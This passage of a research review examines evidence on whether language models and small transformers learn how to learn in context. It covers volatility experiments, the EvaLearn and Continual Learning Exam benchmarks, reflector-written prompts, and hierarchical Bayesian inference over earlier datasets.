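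Wang and colleagues warn that fitted learning rates can reflect other processes. People had a gain rate of 0.935 under the simpler model, which taken literally means that a single win almost erased everything they had learned before. They more likely noticed when the planets had traded places, which the model could only represent as very fast learning. An earlier study by the same group, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), illustrates the problem in language models. The odds in its games never changed, so volatility can't explain why the typical fitted rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 when the two options were equally good, but between 0.17 and 0.33 when one was better.

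The rise in inverse temperature is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictability makes models commit more firmly to a choice. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, by contrast, people chose more randomly when the environment was volatile. But the models' rise is smaller when the fit updates both planets, so part of it probably comes from what the simpler formula leaves out.

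### Experiments that vary how often things change

A more direct test keeps the noise the same and changes only how often switches happen. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* describes the usual version for people, in which the reward probabilities stay constant in one condition and switch periodically in the other. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* reports an experiment that varied the volatility of wins and losses separately. People learned faster from whichever outcomes were volatile, and their inverse temperature did not change noticeably.

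However, people in the foraging study had lower learning rates in the volatile condition, and a reanalysis in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no significant effect of volatility when it used learning rates calculated trial by trial. A language model that showed no significant effect of volatility would therefore not necessarily differ from people.

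*Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* reports the human experiment closest to the question of meta-in-context learning. Participants fished for crabs on six islands in short blocks, and each island required a different initial learning rate. They adjusted their learning rate quickly within a block, and over the experiment they also learned a rate for each island. A participant who returns to an island and starts with the right rate must have learned it in earlier blocks.

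*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) partly addresses this question by testing pretrained language models on sequences in which a hidden state changed at random and influenced each item. Across the settings tested, a state with two equally common values would change as often as every 4 steps on average or as rarely as every 200. The models took longer to approach the best possible predictions when changes were rare. Any learner might, because it takes longer to encounter every state. This measure also concerns accuracy rather than how far one observation moves a prediction.

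In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how much weight models give to old evidence. They showed small versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma 100 observations, such as rolls of a loaded die, and changed the die's favoured face once, at the 51st. They then compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that partly forgets. Before each observation, this learner flattens its current belief by raising it to a power γ between 0 and 1. In the egg example, its learning rate would settle at 1 − γ, so a γ of 0.9 gives a rate of 0.1.

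The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against the standard Bayesian account, but a Bayesian learner who expected changes would also discount old evidence. Every sequence had exactly one change, at the same point, so the experiment can't show whether the models would discount old evidence faster if changes were more frequent.

The clearest positive result comes from *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on slot machines whose payouts changed over time. The network's fitted learning rate was higher in volatile episodes than in stable ones. The researchers ran the same analysis on an artificial player with a fixed learning rate and recovered that rate, so the fitting method had not created the difference. A trained network can therefore adjust its learning rate to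 the data it receives, though this one was trained on such problems throughout.

Transformers can handle abrupt changes too, without anything as simple as a learning rate. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained them on sequences of 30 input–output pairs in which one linear rule replaced another somewhere between the 10th and 20th pair. The ideal learner makes a separate prediction for each possible change point k and averages them:

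prediction = Σₖ (probability that the change came after pair k) × (prediction if it did)

A transformer with information only about the range of possible change points came close to this average. Networks without the exact change point were also less accurate before the change than one that had it. Dudley and colleagues attribute this to hedging against a change that might already have happened. The networks could not have learned from a single sequence when changes usually come, so they had to learn it in training from thousands of others.

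## Whether current models improve over a sequence of whole problems

Researchers can calculate what an ideal learner would do with slot machines or a drifting average, but not with a set of logic puzzles or summaries, so tests that use whole problems usually just count correct answers. A model may get more answers right after earlier problems for several reasons. After working through a few sliding-tile puzzles, it may have learned facts about them, how to write its answer as a list of moves, or a useful method, such as checking each move against the edge of the grid. It may also have become quicker to learn from feedback on a new puzzle. Only this last change would directly show a different way of learning, and an experimenter can't see it without giving the model more than one try at the new puzzle.

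### Seven problems in a row

*EvaLearn* contains 648 problems of six types: summarization, classification, extracting information from a text, and logical, mathematical and sequential reasoning. To screen for difficulty, the researchers kept only problems that three randomly chosen models all got wrong. They built 182 sequences of seven problems, using each problem about twice. All the problems in a sequence are of one type and their order is random, so the later ones are no easier on average. GPT-4o marks each answer against a list of requirements written by people, and its accuracy was above 95% in human checks.

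Nine models from 2024 and 2025 took the test under four conditions. They attempted each problem on its own, after three fixed examples, after all the earlier problems in the sequence with their standard answers, or after the earlier problems with feedback. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Alone | Three fixed examples | Earlier problems with answers | Earlier problems with feedback |
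|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 31.2 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 41.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.6 |
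| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 41.9 | 48.2 | 46.4 |

Seeing earlier problems with feedback clearly helped o3-mini and both versions of Claude. It made little difference to Qwen, GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Pro, and the other three models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell the most, but it fell even more with three fixed examples, so the model may do worse with any examples in the prompt.

The fixed examples also account for part of the gains. They raised o3-mini's score by 5.7 points, more than half of the 10.5 points it gained with feedback. In mathematics, GPT-4o scored 43.3% alone, 54.4% with fixed examples and 61.3% with feedback. The three fixed examples can show a model the format and perhaps a method, but not its own mistakes.

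Seven of the nine models did better with feedback than with standard answers. The printed feedback prompt also contains the standard answers, along with the marking requirements and the judge's assessment of the model's earlier answer. The results don't show whether the models used the assessment to correct a faulty method or used the requirements to learn what earns marks.

The effect of feedback also depended on the type of problem. With feedback, seven of the nine models did better in mathematics than when working alone, and six did better in classification, but seven did worse at summarization and six at extracting information.

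### How *EvaLearn* scores learning speed

To measure how fast a model improves, the researchers fit a straight line to its accuracy at the seven positions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest slope, 2.08, apparently in percentage points per position. This slope is consistent with its overall gain. If it started at 28.4% and rose by 2.08 points per problem, it would average 34.6% over the seven positions, close to the 35.6% it scored.

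With 182 sequences, each slope has a standard error of about 0.7, so a slope of 2.08 is probably not just luck. The slopes for single problem types are much less certain. Sequential reasoning has only 17 sequences, so its standard error is about 2.3. The researchers describe the thinking version of Claude's slope of 1.89 on those problems as meaningful learning, but it is smaller than the standard error.

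Another of the five measures, the average position of the first correct answer, was 1.57 for o3-mini. A model that got each problem right 64.8% of the time and learned nothing from earlier problems would score 1.54, so this measure mostly reflects how good the model already is.

A larger difficulty is that the model answers each problem only once. If each problem counts as a task, every score comes from a first attempt, and there are no later trials to show faster learning. If the whole sequence counts as one task, such as "solve sliding puzzles", the seven problems are its trials, and rising scores are ordinary in-context learning. *EvaLearn* measures something useful either way, but it can't show that a model has become quicker to learn a new problem.

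### Two examples of what models took from earlier problems

The paper gives two examples as evidence that models use their experience. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to follow directions through a maze. When given the maze on its own, it confused north with south at the final turn and ended at the wrong exit. When the same maze came third in a sequence, it defined its directions first, noted which way it was facing after each turn, and found the correct exit. This looks like a reusable method, although a single pair of answers could also differ by chance.

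The other case is a sliding puzzle on a four-by-four grid, where DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning refers to the answer to the previous puzzle and suggests that a similar pattern might work. The paper describes the result as "genuine experiential learning capability". But R1's answer begins by moving the blank space up three times, which is impossible because the blank starts in the third row. R1's list of positions ends with the blank in the top row, while the goal has it in the bottom row. The eleven moves are identical to the standard answer to another four-by-four puzzle in the benchmark, so R1 seems to have copied an old answer.

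### Newer models and repeated attempts

In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The six benchmarks included *EvaLearn*. Three of their methods supplied experience from other problems, as solved examples or running notes on useful strategies, and averaged about 63%. Letting a model attempt the same problem repeatedly gave 66.8% without feedback and 71.0% when the model criticised its own answers.

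The repeated attempts used far more computation. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, models produced about 107,000 tokens when they retried without feedback, compared with 11,000 for one of the methods that kept notes. The result therefore does not show that experience from other problems is useless, but it also gives no sign that newer models gain much from it by default.

When a model improves over repeated attempts at the same problem, it is learning within that problem. *Seq@K* (2026) proposes scoring this by whether a model solves a task within K attempts, with feedback after each failure. The score depends on how informative the feedback is and how the prompt keeps the history. No one has combined this score with *EvaLearn*'s design. Researchers could do so by giving a model six problems and then several tries at a seventh, and comparing how much each round of feedback helped with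 and without the first six.

### Learning from earlier games

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from psychology and education to divide learning into three types: learning from an instructor, from concepts such as rules and definitions, and from the model's own experience. The experiments on learning from an instructor trained the learner's weights, so they aren't evidence about learning from the prompt.

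Qwen2.5 models of four sizes played games, always against Qwen2.5-32B. For concepts, the models received a written description of a game's rules and strategies before play. For experience, each model chose three of its earlier games to keep in the prompt.

Both kinds of help made the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, play worse. With experience, its win rate fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in checkers and from 0.45 to 0.20 in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The 32-billion-weight model's win rate rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in Stratego and from 0.6 to 0.9 in a game of deception. Each rate comes from about 20 games, so the rise in Stratego is roughly four extra wins and could be luck. The smallest model's decline and the larger models' gains are more convincing together than any single comparison.

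More experience doesn't always help, even for larger models. In a separate mathematics test, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the first few solved examples, then declined, and dropped sharply beyond 900.

In each of the eight games in the LearnArena benchmark, the tested model receives a summary of the rules, advice from its opponent on three past games, and encouragement to analyse those games itself. GPT-4o did best, with an average win rate of 0.77 across the eight games, although the paper gives the average as 0.75 in one place and 0.70 in another. Qwen3-14B came second with 0.60.

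LearnArena gives models help in every condition, so these numbers mix playing skill with learning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.51 against what appears to be a copy of itself, about what two equal players would score without help, though draws and the order of play could hide some benefit from the help. The separate experiments with and without help are more informative, but the help there probably improved knowledge of the game and its tactics. A win rate over 20 games doesn't show whether a model learned a new game, or a new opponent's habits, any faster.

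*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) includes the missing condition without experience and compares models with people. Models improved measurably, but their gains were unstable as experience accumulated, while people improved faster and more steadily.

### Turning experience into instructions

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) separate the model that acts from the model that learns. They call their set-up the In-context Training task.

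1. The actor model attempts three or five tasks of one type, guided by a system prompt (standing instructions that come before each task).
2. The reflector model reads those instructions and a full record of the attempts. It writes an analysis and a new system prompt.
3. The researchers score the new prompt by having the actor use it on a fixed set of held-out tasks.
4. The actor attempts a fresh batch with the new prompt, and the cycle repeats for ten turns.

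The reflector receives only the latest prompt and the latest batch, so older lessons survive only if they are written into the prompt. The actor attempts each task in a batch only once, unlike in LaMer and similar methods, which train a model across episodes in which it returns to the same puzzle.

The actor and the reflector were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Shalev and colleagues trained only the reflector. In each training step, the reflector wrote eight candidate prompts, the actor replayed the same batch with each one, and they updated the reflector's weights to favour the prompts that earned more reward. They then tested it on two types of task from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and four from MiniHack, a dungeon game played here on small grids. None of these task types appeared in training.

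For each run, Shalev and colleagues picked the best of ten prompts and reported its score on the same held-out tasks they had used to pick it. The initial prompt's score is an average without this selection, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The table's third column gives an estimate of the initial prompt's best score in ten tries, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the published spread, which puts the best of ten about 1.54 standard deviations above average. The last two columns give results for batches of three and five. All figures are success rates in per cent.

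| Task type | Initial prompt | Initial prompt, estimated best of ten | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and place it | 13.3 | 20 | 42.4 / 38.8 | 49.2 / 48.0 |
| Place two objects | 27.7 | 38 | 34.6 / 28.3 | 42.5 / 41.2 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 46 | 48.4 / 42.8 | 51.9 / 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 39 | 34.7 / 32.2 | 38.4 / 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 33 | 26.6 / 22.8 | 30.0 / 34.1 |
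| Zap an item | 10.4 | 19 | 18.8 / 23.1 | 14.1 / 27.8 |

On the cooling task, even the untrained reflector improved the actor far more than luck could explain. On reading and putting on items, the trained reflector's best prompts did about as well as the initial prompt might have done with ten tries. Comparing the two reflectors is fairer, because both had ten tries. Training helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and with batches of five it added 8.5 points on average.

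Training on MiniHack also partly carried over to ALFWorld. The reflector trained on MiniHack beat the untrained one on four of six household tasks with batches of five, but did worse on all six with batches of three.

The printed examples suggest that much of the gain came from knowledge of the domain. The actor's initial prompt in MiniHack was to explore and find its goal, with no explanation of what the goal was. After reading a few attempts, the reflector added an instruction to pick up an item and read it. For the cooling task, it added an instruction to try the fridge. One new prompt also had the actor keep exploring until it had tried every direction, which is closer to a reusable method.

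Shalev and colleagues conclude that learning from experience can itself be learned. That seems right, but the reflector improved through training, which changed its weights. Within a run of ten turns, the reflector follows the same procedure and only the actor's instructions change. There also isn't much evidence that the prompts kept getting better. The paper plots the best score so far, which can't fall. If all ten prompts in a run were equally good, the best-scoring one would come after the fourth turn in about 60% of runs. The actual shares were 45% and 55% in ALFWorld and between 32% and 38% in MiniHack.

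### Professional work in five levels

The newest test uses much stronger models. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. An agent here is a language model with tools and a memory it can write to. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes for a computer chip at the first level and needs that list again at later levels. The model's weights stay fixed, but its memory carries over between levels and between tasks.

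With feedback and a second try after each failure, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, the median gain from feedback and the second try was 5.3 percentage points. Part of this gain could come from the second try alone, and passing a level this way also lets the system attempt the next one.

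*Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes accumulating knowledge about tasks from getting better at acquiring it, and notes that an agent can accumulate knowledge with a fixed learning procedure. Its main results don't separate the two, because agents keep their memory in both conditions. But the benchmark allows a run to start at a later level, such as the fourth, with the necessary files supplied. Researchers could compare agents that start there with agents that worked through the first three levels. A higher first-try pass rate among the experienced agents would show that their experience had been useful. If they also improved more after feedback on levels that both groups had failed, that would suggest the experience had made them better at learning.

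## Transformers trained to infer a prior from earlier datasets

Researchers can choose the distribution that synthetic tasks come from, which they can't do with real puzzles. They can train a small transformer from scratch on prompts that contain several related tasks, calculate the best possible prediction for each prompt, and measure how far the network falls short of it. This lets them test whether a network with fixed weights can learn on two levels at all.

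### Twenty datasets and a target

Zhu and colleagues built their training prompts in four steps. In the simplest version, the steps were as follows.

1. They drew a hidden number μ at random between −8 and 8.
2. They drew 21 tasks. Each was a linear rule with eight inputs, and each of its eight coefficients came from a bell curve centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1.
3. They generated 50 input–output pairs for each task and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the outputs.
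4. They joined the pairs into one sequence, with a special marker before each of the first 20 datasets and a different marker before the last one, the target.

The network therefore reads 1,000 solved examples from other tasks before it reaches the target. It has eight layers and was trained on 10 million such sequences. The training loss included only its errors on the target.

A learner that knows only the range of μ has an expected squared error of about 179 on the first target output. Knowing μ would reduce the error to 8.25. The earlier tasks have 160 coefficients in total, enough to estimate μ to within about 0.08, so a good learner could use them to remove about 95% of its initial error before seeing any target data.

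The coefficients always spread around μ by the same amount, so once the earlier datasets have revealed μ, differences in μ between prompts change only the transformer's first guess.

### How close the network comes to the right answer

Zhu and colleagues compared the network with two Bayesian references. The oracle is given the true μ and only the target data. The hierarchical sampler is given the same datasets as the network and has to infer μ from them, but it starts with the correct statistical model, including the range of μ. The network had to learn this model in training. Where no exact formula exists, the references use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates Bayes' rule by drawing many random values of the unknowns, drawing plausible values more often.

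The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. For example, predicting 65% when the oracle predicts 70% gives a divergence of just under 0.006.

On the linear tasks, the network's divergence was negligible regardless of the number of target examples, and the network closely matched the hierarchical sampler. A second network given only the target data did consistently worse.

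The researchers also used logistic regression, where the output is yes or no and the coefficients determine the probability of a yes. The table gives the divergences after 20 target examples, in thousandths. The last column gives results outside the training range.

| Predictor | μ = 0 | μ = 4 | μ = 8 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler that knows μ | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hierarchical sampler | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
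| Transformer with earlier datasets | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Transformer without them | 12.6 | 14.1 | 37.0 | 62.7 |

The first row is not zero because it compares a shorter run of the sampler with the long run used as the oracle. Differences of about 0.001 therefore mean little, and the network's small lead over the hierarchical sampler at μ = 8 is probably due to chance.

At μ = 10 the network's lead is larger, but the comparison is less fair because the sampler assumes that μ is at most 8 and so can't reach the right answer. The network has no such hard limit, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that it extrapolates to new priors. But its training didn't determine what it should do outside the range, so success just outside it doesn't guarantee success further away.

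More training would not be enough to rescue the network that sees only the target data. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, show that the expected squared error of a predictor splits into two parts:

error = distance from the ideal Bayesian prediction + uncertainty that remains for the ideal learner

Training can reduce only the first part. The second depends on the information the prompt contains about the task. In their analysis, each prompt contains one task, so only more examples of that task can reduce this uncertainty. Earlier datasets that share the same μ are another source of information.

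### Evidence that the earlier datasets act as a prior

A prior should matter less as data from the target accumulate. With five target examples, the network without earlier datasets could not match the oracle. With 20, Zhu and colleagues report that it caught up with the network that had them, but their table still shows a gap. Even at μ = 0, the divergence is 0.0126 without earlier datasets and 0.0051 with them, although both are small. The gap is still wide at μ = 8, perhaps because most answers are then nearly certain, so each one reveals little about the size of the coefficients.

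The fading is also evidence against pooling. If the network treated the 1,000 earlier examples as examples of the target task, 20 examples that actually came from it would hardly affect its predictions. The direct comparison with a pooling learner, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether more earlier datasets give the network a more stable estimate of the prior. They kept the target data fixed and drew ten different sets of earlier datasets from the same prior. The predictions varied because each set reflects the prior slightly differently. The average divergence between two predictions fell from 0.0074 with one earlier dataset to 0.0036 with five, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.0009 with 30, as expected if the network estimates the prior from a growing sample.

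These figures come from four networks, each trained with a different number of earlier datasets. A single network trained with anywhere from zero to ten earlier datasets did equally well within that range, but not with more than ten.

| Earlier datasets | Network's divergence from the oracle | Hierarchical sampler's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 |
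| 15 | 0.029 | 0.0022 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.0022 |

Going from 10 datasets to 15 made the network's predictions about 20 times worse, while the sampler's improved slightly. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of this to the sequences being far longer than any in training. If so, the network learned to combine evidence about priors only in prompts about as long as those it was trained on.

A Bayesian learner's predictions should not depend on the order of the earlier datasets. Nothing in this network's design enforces this, but shuffling the datasets changed its predictions by only 0.0002 on average.

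### Priors with heavy tails and twisted shapes

The earlier datasets can also contain information about how to respond to new data. If the prior and the noise are both bell curves, a learner should move its estimate the same fraction of the way towards an observation, however surprising the observation is. If extreme tasks are fairly common, it should instead move almost all the way towards a very surprising observation.

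Zhu and colleagues tested this with Student's t distributions, which look like bell curves but produce extreme values more often. The parameter ν sets how heavy the tails are, and the network had to infer both ν and the centre from the earlier datasets. All the test priors were centred on zero, so they differed only in their tails.

A network trained with only the lightest tails still worked on moderately heavy ones, but failed once the tails were so heavy that the distribution lacked a finite variance or even a mean. Networks trained on a range that included very heavy tails nearly matched the oracle at every setting. The hierarchical sampler, restricted to the same ranges, succeeded and failed at nearly the same settings as the networks.

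Zhu and colleagues consider this shared pattern strong evidence that the network has learned hierarchical inference. It is better evidence than good scores alone, because the network could have failed in other ways. But other learners trained on the same narrow range might also fail in the same places. The published comparison also doesn't show how a network performs without earlier datasets, so it is unclear how much those datasets contributed to the success.

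The hardest synthetic priors were eight-dimensional bell curves twisted into spirals. The researchers created the twist by rotating each point by an amount that depended on its distance from the centre. Each prompt had a different twist, defined by 28 hidden numbers. Within the training range, the network's predictions were about as good as the hierarchical sampler's.

Outside that range, at μ = 12, the network's divergence was 0.262 and the sampler's was 0.246, a difference within the margin of error. Both are far larger than the divergences in the logistic test, so agreement with the sampler no longer means a nearly correct answer. The network took about 6 milliseconds and the sampler took more than four and a half hours, and this difference in speed accounts for much of the practical interest in the method.

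### Temperatures in central Europe

Zhu and colleagues also trained networks on real weather data, where nobody knows the true prior. Each dataset had 300 temperatures from a small patch of central Europe at three times of day. The network predicted temperature from latitude, longitude, time and elevation. It was given either the target dataset alone or the target dataset and two earlier datasets from the same patch at other times.

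The earlier datasets helped when training covered the whole of 2019. On data from 2020, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from −2.00 to −2.31, so the network assigned the actual temperatures a probability density about a third higher.

But the earlier datasets worsened the score from −0.39 to 7.13 when the network trained on the first half of 2019 and was tested on the second. With them, its squared error was larger than the variance of the temperatures in training. The problem did not show up before the test, since the earlier datasets had improved the score on the last two weeks of June from −1.28 to −2.06.

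Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network relied on relationships between datasets that held in the first half of the year but not in the second. A variant that treats the earlier datasets as an unordered set also did worse with them, but only slightly, scoring −0.20 instead of −0.58. So a network can learn a way of using earlier datasets that is wrong for a new season.

### Contexts that share a common base

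Markers separate the tasks in those prompts. The 64-symbol sequences that Feder and Urbanke used mix the tasks, because each symbol's row of probabilities is in effect a task and the sequence keeps switching between rows.

The hidden preference that all the rows share is a base distribution. Each row multiplies the base by its own random factors and rescales the results to add up to 1. With three symbols, a base of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give products of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, which rescale to 40%, 50% and 10%. The rows also share a depth, which controls how much they differ. At depth 0 every row equals the base, and at depth 8 each row puts most of its probability on a few symbols.

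The right answer comes from a predictor that Feder and Urbanke call informed Bayes. It is given the process that generates the sequences but has to infer each sequence's base, depth and rows. In the earlier test on symbols with no direct evidence, it gained 0.799 bits over an even guess, and the transformer gained 0.793.

A predictor that only counts how often each symbol has appeared does nearly as well when the depth is small. At depth 8, after 64 tokens, the counting predictor was 0.211 bits worse than informed Bayes, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse, which is about the size of the measurement error. The counts probably mislead because they reflect the rows that the sequence has passed through. The transformer must be doing something better than pooling the counts, but this result isn't enough to tell what.

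This took a fairly large network by the standards of the study. Two layers were not enough, but networks with eight layers and four times as many training sequences came within 0.007 bits of informed Bayes over the first 64 tokens. Because size and training increased together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Another experiment by Feder and Urbanke shows a limit on what the prompt can change. They trained a network on sequences in which each symbol stands for a pair of values that change independently, then shuffled the symbols' labels so that they no longer matched the pairs. Informed Bayes cannot adapt to the new labels, because it considers only sequences built from independent pairs. In theory, its loss should stay about 2.24 bits per token above that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss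 was 2.31 bits per token above that predictor's.

The network thus kept an assumption from training despite a thousand tokens of contrary evidence. Earlier material changed which sources within a family it treated as likely, but it continued to assume that the source came from that family.

### One observation per task

Statisticians have long studied an extreme version of this problem under the name of empirical Bayes, which means estimating a prior from many parallel problems. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers, each with a personal accident rate, and knows only how many accidents each had last year. If 600 had none and 240 had one, a classic formula by Herbert Robbins estimates the rate of a driver with x accidents as

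(x + 1) × (number of drivers with x + 1 accidents) / (number with x accidents)

The estimate for a driver with a clean record is 1 × 240/600 = 0.4 accidents a year, not zero. Each driver is a task with only one observation, so the estimate depends heavily on the other drivers.

Anzo Teh and colleagues found in earlier work that transformers trained on invented populations could beat a leading statistical method at this problem. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) ask why this training should work for populations unlike those in the training data. Each of their training populations has only a few distinct rates, drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum and mixed in random proportions.

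They prove that the ideal Bayesian learner for this recipe does well on every population whose rates stay below the maximum. With n drivers, its average squared error exceeds that of a learner who knows the true population by at most

C · (log n)³ / (n · (log log n)²)

where C does not depend on n or on the population. This excess shrinks towards zero as n grows, and it is within a factor of about log n of the best that any method can guarantee. The reason is that the recipe gives some probability to populations that closely resemble any possible one. As the counts accumulate, the learner's beliefs concentrate on populations that would produce nearly the same counts as the real one.

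The theorem concerns the ideal learner, and Cannella and colleagues assume that a transformer comes close to it. They checked this assumption in simplified cases with two, five or ten possible populations, where the exact answer is easy to compute, and the transformer's estimates were very close to the exact ones. In a separate test with 512 counts, a transformer trained with the full procedure beat the standard statistical method on two kinds of population that it had not trained on.

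As the number of counts grows beyond what the network saw in training, its estimates keep improving for a while and then level off. This happens because the network has no information about position, so it registers the proportion of drivers with each count but not how many drivers there are. Duplicating every driver would leave its estimates unchanged. With four times as many drivers as in training, each driver should therefore carry a quarter of the normal weight as evidence. Cannella and colleagues compared the network with Bayesian learners that discount the evidence to different degrees, and it most closely matched the learner with the discount this reasoning predicts.

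### What the training supplied

All these networks were trained on huge numbers of sequences with the same nested structure as the test. Zhu and colleagues also marked where each task began and trained the network only on the last one. These results show that one fixed network can carry out two levels of inference, but not that training on ordinary text produces this ability.

Ordinary text has some nested structure: a writer's habits recur across many chapters, for instance, and the rows of a table share a format. Feder and Urbanke suggest that documents with such shared features resemble their sequences with a common base. But they expect the network not to match informed Bayes when the training data do not come from a stable family of sources, because there is then no single ideal predictor for it to approximate. Their evidence comes from networks with at most 26 million weights and alphabets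 of at most 64 symbols.

The language models that gained nothing from earlier tasks in the 2023 falling-lines experiment were also transformers, and far larger than the ones described here. Given these results, their failure is unlikely to reflect a basic limit of the architecture, and their training is a more plausible explanation.

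## Choosing among learning algorithms from the context

A statistician with a new dataset often doesn't know which method will suit it. She can set some of the data aside, fit several methods to the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the part she set aside. If a transformer could do this within a prompt, its choice of learning algorithm would depend on the context. This seems to be a stronger kind of adaptation than inferring a prior from earlier datasets.

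### Testing several penalties on held-out examples

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, prove that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out this procedure. Their main example is ridge regression, which fits a linear rule but penalises large coefficients. For a line through the origin with one input, the fitted slope is

slope = (average of x · y) / (average of x² + λ)

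where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares. A larger λ pulls the slope towards zero, which helps when the data are noisy and a steep slope may be an accident.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the examples into a training part and a validation part.
2. Run ridge regression on the training part, once for each penalty on a fixed list.
3. Measure the average squared error of each fitted rule on the validation part.
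4. Predict the new output with the rule that has the lowest error.

Suppose the training part has two examples, with inputs of 1 and −1 and outputs of 3 and −1. The validation part has inputs of 1 and 2, with outputs of 1.2 and 1.8.

| Penalty λ | Fitted slope | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

The procedure picks a penalty of 1 and predicts an output of 3 for a new input of 3, whereas least squares would have predicted 6.

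In the transformer that Bai and colleagues construct, each layer performs one step of gradient descent, adjusting the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The network computes these coefficients while it reads the prompt, without changing its own weights. Separate attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) handle the different penalties, and three further layers compare the validation errors. The number of heads grows in proportion to the number of penalties. The number of layers grows by about the same amount for each extra decimal place of accuracy.

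The construction differs from the statistician's procedure in two ways. The input already labels each example as training or validation, so the network doesn't have to make the split. The network also outputs a weighted average of the predictions from all the rules whose validation errors are close to the lowest, rather than the prediction of the best rule alone.

How well this works depends on how reliable the validation errors are. The network's expected error can exceed that of the best rule by a small tolerance plus twice the largest gap between a rule's validation error and its true error. (The published bound counts this gap only once, but the validation error may be too low for a bad rule and too high for a good one.)

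Bai and colleagues also construct a network that chooses its algorithm before running any. It checks whether all outputs in the prompt are 0 or 1. If they are, it uses logistic regression, and if they vary continuously, it uses least squares. A single layer with six heads can perform this check.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. Bai and colleagues add that, with enough training sequences, the network with the lowest training loss would predict nearly as well as their construction. But ordinary training may not find that network, and a network that predicts equally well may work differently.

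### What trained networks do with mixed problems

Bai and colleagues trained transformers on linear problems with 20 inputs. In one experiment, half the sequences had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and half had 0.5. The trained network came close to the best possible error at both noise levels, and no single fixed penalty did as well on both. Networks trained at only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other. Another network, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, nearly matched least squares on the regression problems and logistic regression on the classification problems.

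Bai and colleagues conclude that the networks must be selecting algorithms "to some extent", but they compared only predictions and left the networks' internal workings to future research.

"Selecting an algorithm" is a debatable description of the noise experiment. The best penalty for n examples with d inputs is dσ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 20 inputs and 20 examples, that gives 0.01 for the low noise level and 0.25 for the high one. Choosing a penalty is therefore the same as estimating the noise. An ideal Bayesian learner would average the ridge regressions rather than choose one, giving more weight to those whose noise level fits the data.

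The two approaches also make similar predictions. Bai and colleagues prove that, in large problems with K noise levels and n examples, the extra error of their construction over the ideal learner is at most proportional to ((log K)/n)^(1/3), so eight times as many examples halve the bound. Accurate predictions alone don't show whether a network compares finished regressions or follows one rule with an unknown noise level. Switching between regression and classification is a more obvious change of method, but the output values alone are enough to trigger it.

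Each prompt in these experiments contained only one dataset, so the network had to estimate the noise level from the current task. If several datasets with the same noise level came first, a network could determine the right penalty before the new task began. Earlier tasks would then have changed its learning procedure. This would be easy to test, but Bai and colleagues did not include such prompts.

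### Evidence against a fixed list of algorithms

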